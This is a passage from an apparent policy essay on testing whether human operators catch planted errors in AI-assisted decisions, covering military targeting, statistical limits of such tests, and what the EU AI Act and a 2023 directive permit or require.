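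Planting false targets in live operations is much more dangerous. If an officer approved one, only a technical block would prevent a real strike, and the block might fail. Officers who knew about the practice might also approve a doubtful target, assuming it was a test. An airport screener who wrongly suspects a test loses very little by pressing the button anyway. For strikes planned days ahead, it may be safer for testers to insert an outdated satellite image into a practice file not connected to any weapon and see whether the staff ask for a newer one.

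True outcomes are also uncertain in war, where it may be impossible to establish whether a man killed in a strike was a fighter. Test designers would have to use cases with a settled answer, which are probably easier than the ones that cause trouble. In Tan's example, tanks scatter after an operator has selected their formation. Specialists disagree about whether the original approval still applies, so there is no correct response to score. A second team that has not seen the software's ranking could still assess a sample of planned targets. Disagreement between the teams would at least identify targets that need another look before an attack.

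Rare errors cause a different problem. Airports can permanently keep threats at about 3% of bags, but a military can make errors frequent only in exercises. In combat, a crew may have seen hundreds of correct identifications in a row. Testing a crew on 60 errors at a realistic rate of one per 1,000 identifications would take 60,000 identifications. Fifty crews could share them at 1,200 each, but the result would describe the weapon and its training as a whole, and the average could hide one dangerously inattentive crew. Pooled results suit senior review, which approves a type of weapon, better than they suit certifying individual crews.

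Finally, an enemy will look for the errors that crews miss. If trainers divide 60 planted errors equally among six kinds of deception, a crew that catches them all has passed only ten tests of each kind. Its miss rate for any one kind could still be as high as 26%. Because an enemy needs only one kind that works, the crew's worst result matters more than its average. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns that an adversary who learns the test cases can optimise against them, and recommends keeping them secret and changing them regularly. But a good result doesn't show that a crew would catch a deception that nobody on the testing team thought of.

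### What the two texts permit and require

Neither the AI Act nor the 2023 directive expressly requires planted-error tests, and neither prohibits them.

Under the AI Act, a provider could include them in the tests it must run before sale. A deployer could also run them, because the Act leaves it free to organise its own activities, as long as it followed the provider's instructions and the law on monitoring staff. The draft standard's clause on testing for automation bias might eventually make a test of this kind the normal way to comply.

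*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* points out that the results of such tests in one workplace may not apply to another, and that it is unclear how often to repeat them after software updates or staff changes. One solution it suggests is to start with a checklist and add a test when the answers are not clear enough. But a checklist can produce very clear answers even when oversight does not work, so the same money would be better spent on testing a random sample of deployers, including those with perfect files.

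The directive comes closer to requiring such tests for weapons under senior review, because it requires demonstrations before fielding. The three officials could ask for the crews' hit and false-alarm rates, but they do not have to. For exempt weapons, the general testing and training requirements allow the same tests.

Voluntary testing can put a company at a disadvantage. If a retailer finds that its recruiters miss 60% of planted errors, an authority can demand the record of that result, while a competitor that never tested has nothing to hand over. Regulators could reduce this disincentive by treating a bad result as evidence of compliance if the company promptly made changes in response, and by treating the absence of any test as a reason to inspect.
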